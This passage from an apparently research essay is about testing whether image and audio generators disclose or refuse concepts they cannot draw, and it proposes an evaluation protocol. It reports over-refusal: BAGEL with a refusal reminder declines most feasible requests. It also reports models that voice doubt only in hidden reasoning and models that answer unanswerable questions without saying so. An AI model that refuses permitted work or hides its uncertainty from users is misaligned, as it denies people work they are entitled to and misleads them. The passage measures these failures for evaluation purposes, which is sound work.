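Like PUNC's captioner, a judge model may mistake an ocelot for a kodkod. If it does so 30% of the time, a generator that draws only ocelots would appear to draw kodkods correctly in 30% of its attempts, and a tester might conclude that the generator had partly learned what a kodkod looks like.

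*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, argues that judge models inherit the blind spots of the generators they evaluate. Its example is LongCat-Image, whose developers found that multimodal language models often fail on rare Chinese characters, so the developers scored those characters with a text-recognition program instead.

Average agreement with people doesn't rule this out. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a broad test of image generation, the rank correlation between a judge model's ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 on general criteria, about the same as between two people. Agreement varies more on narrower questions. Yu and colleagues found 89% agreement on questions about relations between things, across all subjects, but 71%, the lowest, on questions about the traits of particular entities within general social knowledge. Telling a kodkod from an ocelot depends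 on traits, so agreement was lowest in the area that matters most here.

Using two judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 20% of substitutes, both will accept only 4% when their errors are independent, but the full 20% when they make the same errors. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports that a second judge from another model family made the same kind of error as the first, though the second judge's error was smaller and statistically clear in only one of two comparisons with human raters.

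Changing the judge's task is more promising. *FineGRAIN* found that a judge was more likely to call an image correct if it saw the original prompt. Hiding the prompt avoids this bias, but then the judge has to identify a kodkod from memory. Li and colleagues give their judge a correct reference picture, and Wang and colleagues do the same for many of their prompts. The judge can then compare two pictures, which requires less knowledge than naming a rare animal.

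Detailed checklists can help as well. *LongBanana* (2026), which tests pictures made from many references, compared two automatic judges with 46,700 human labels on 900 outputs. A judge that worked through a checklist matched the human label on individual items 16 percentage points more often than one that assessed everything in a single pass. The correlation between the judge's and humans' overall scores rose only from 0.84 to 0.87, so a judge can agree closely with people on overall scores and still get many details wrong.

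Before using a judge, a tester should check whether it can recognize the concept in real photographs. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) uses three existing question sets, WorldVQA, SimpleVQA and ViQuAE, to test whether models can identify things in pictures. These can screen out weak judges, but a good average score doesn't show that a judge can recognize a kodkod. To test that, the tester could show the judge 20 photographs each of kodkods and ocelots, and drop the concept if the judge misidentifies more than one of either. Human judges need the same check because most people would fail it.

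No judge can check for some concepts, because even a correct picture doesn't reveal them. Dai and colleagues reported nationality and three other attributes separately for this reason. When they asked judge models which of two attributes a neutral picture showed, the models answered "neither" more than 70% of the time for these four.

### Does the statement match the picture?

If a system discloses a substitute, the tester also has to check that the disclosure is true. A model may write "This shows an ocelot" but draw a lynx.

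*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a model's pictures follow what it has just written. Its 2,000 prompts require some reasoning before drawing, such as working out how many apples remain after several people take some. On a subset of 500, BAGEL's written reasoning reached the right conclusion 93.4% of the time, but only 17.8% of its pictures were correct. When BAGEL drew from only the final description it had written, with everything else deleted, 62.6% of its pictures were correct, so inability alone can't explain the failures.

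The earlier reasoning seems to interfere with the drawing. Yang and colleagues found that BAGEL's image generation still placed more than half as much attention on the intermediate reasoning as on the final description. Repeating the description eight times, which lengthened the text without adding information, lowered the score by only six points, so length explains little of the gap.

These models write before they draw, so a disclosure note written at that stage is a prediction of the picture, not a description. It would be safer for the system to write the note after looking at the finished picture. In a test, a judge who hasn't seen the note should describe the picture, and the tester should then compare that description with the note. A general warning such as "AI images may contain errors" shouldn't count as disclosure, since a system could attach it to every picture without detecting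 any substitution.

A model can also have relevant information and leave it out of the answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. In each pair, one video contains enough information to answer a question about the outcome. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself has no answer. The table shows how often three of the models declined to answer, with and without an instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

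| Model | Unanswerable, no instruction | Unanswerable, with instruction | Answerable, no instruction | Answerable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 High | 10% | 57% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 High could evidently tell many of the cases apart, but they usually answered anyway unless told that they could decline. Gemma also refused more often when told this, but much less selectively. Abstention should therefore be tested with and without that instruction, because a good result with it doesn't show how the model will respond to ordinary users.

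Pramono and colleagues also trained a simple probe on the internal state of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe separated answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 91%, even when they trained it on one set of videos and tested it on another. They chose the best layer using the test videos, so this figure is somewhat optimistic. Changing the internal state along a single direction made the model decline more or less often, which is good evidence that the signal can affect its answers. Developers could use the same technique to check whether a generator's refusals depend on an internal signal that a concept is missing.

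This may not carry over to missing concepts, since a generator that lacks the kodkod may have no comparable signal to suppress.

A model that expresses doubt only in its hidden reasoning has not disclosed that doubt to the user. One study examined about 100 invented answers from each of several models. In 24% of those from Qwen3-VL Think, the reasoning expressed doubt but the final answer did not. A tester who reads the reasoning might count these cases as disclosures, but a user who sees only the answer would not know about the doubt.

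### How many refusals are justified?

A test also has to penalize unnecessary refusals. Pramono and colleagues combine both kinds of error with accuracy in a single score:

$$\text{score} = A \times \max(0,\; R - F)$$

The score is $A \times (R - F)$, where $A$ is accuracy on answerable questions, $R$ is the share of unanswerable questions the model declines and $F$ is the share of answerable ones it declines. A model that declines every question or none of them scores zero. Applied to Shi and colleagues' impossible edits, the formula gives VisTA-BAGEL $0.743 \times (0.930 - 0.008)$, or about 0.69. The original BAGEL, when reminded that it may refuse, gets about 0.09.

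Such a score still doesn't show how often a refusal is justified in ordinary use, because half of the requests in the benchmark were impossible. If a share $\pi$ of real requests is impossible, the share of refusals that are justified is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 requests.

| Model | Impossible requests | Justified refusals | Mistaken refusals | Share justified |
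|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisTA-BAGEL | 5% | 465 | 76 | 86% |
| VisTA-BAGEL | 1% | 93 | 79 | 54% |
| BAGEL with reminder | 5% | 275 | 2,746 | 9% |
| BAGEL with reminder | 1% | 55 | 2,861 | 2% |

VisTA-BAGEL's accuracy on each type of request is the same in both of its rows. The share of its refusals that are justified falls from 86% to 54% only because there are fewer impossible requests. A user would usually be right to ignore a refusal from BAGEL with the reminder.

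The 54% is also quite uncertain. VisTA-BAGEL wrongly refused about eight of 1,050 feasible requests, a false refusal rate of 0.8%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the share of justified refusals from about 39% to 74%. For 90% of refusals to be justified when 1% of requests are impossible, the false refusal rate would have to be about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low takes roughly 3,000 feasible requests with no mistaken refusals.

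The same arithmetic applies to missing concepts, but nobody has published comparable refusal rates for them. The share of requests that involve a missing concept also varies between users. A biologist who illustrates rare species will request missing concepts far more often than someone who makes birthday cards, so the same generator's refusals could be mostly correct for the biologist but mostly mistaken for the card maker.

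### A proposed test for image generators

No existing benchmark covers all of these points. The following protocol is a proposal, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

1. *Fix the system.* Record the version and any search or prompt rewriting. Test the generator with search off, then test the complete product separately.
2. *Choose the concepts.* Collect 200 candidates with reference pictures, including recent things, rare older things and, if the developer cooperates, concepts held out or erased. Pair each with a concept that the generator can draw and whose name looks equally unusual.
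3. *Confirm the gaps.* Turn refusals off and check each candidate in the same way as for training labels, keeping only those with at most one recognizable picture in 20. If refusals can't be turned off, ask for a best attempt and report that this evidence is weaker.
4. *Vary the request.* Send each prompt as it is, with a reference picture attached, with the paired concept instead, and with an impossible condition added. Repeat the set with an explicit statement that the system may decline.
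5. *Sort the responses.* Separate correct pictures, silent substitutes, substitutes with an accurate note, substitutes with a wrong or generic note, refusals that identify the missing concept, refusals for other reasons, and blanks. Retry the blanks, but never count them as abstention.
6. *Check the judges.* Use only judges who have passed the photograph test for that concept, and hide the system's notes from them. Have people review a random sample of every type of response.
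7. *Measure the cost to ordinary users.* Send 3,000 everyday requests that the system can meet and count the refusals and unnecessary warnings. Report the share of justified refusals for several assumed rates of missing concepts.

With 200 confirmed gaps, a measured refusal rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. A first trial could use fewer. Results should be kept separate for each source of concepts, because a system that declines only invented words has probably learned to detect odd spelling.

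### Changes for audio

For audio, recordings replace the reference pictures. Listeners usually need several, because ghazals, for example, vary in singer, tempo and instruments. The listeners should know the tradition well and hear a mix of real and generated excerpts, unlabeled and of similar sound quality. If they can't identify the real ones, their verdict on the generated ones is weak evidence. A literature search found no study that tested automatic judges on rare genres or accents, so human listeners are necessary for now.

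For accents, listeners should choose from a list that includes likely substitutes and "none of these". Asking them whether a voice sounds Nigerian encourages them to say yes, much as showing a judge model the prompt encourages it to agree. Attaching a reference here means supplying a recording of a speaker with the accent. If the system can clone the accent from the recording but not produce it from a written request, it can make the sounds and lacks only the link between them and the accent's name.

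Invented words are a poor test for speech because a reader can pronounce most of them, such as "Trelvick", by the usual rules. Names with irregular readings are a better test, provided the tester knows which reading is right. The prompt for 東海林 would have to specify that this person is called Shōji, perhaps in an earlier sentence that spells out the name. Otherwise Tōkairin is a legitimate reading, and the system's only error is not mentioning the alternative. A spelling that makes the pronunciation explicit serves the same purpose for speech as a reference picture does for images.

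Native listeners should check the audio, because a speech recognizer may turn a slightly wrong name into a familiar one and hide the mistake. Testers also need to listen to files that seem empty. Silence, static or a hum may be a technical fault, and as with a blank picture, the user can't tell from it that the system hasn't learned something.
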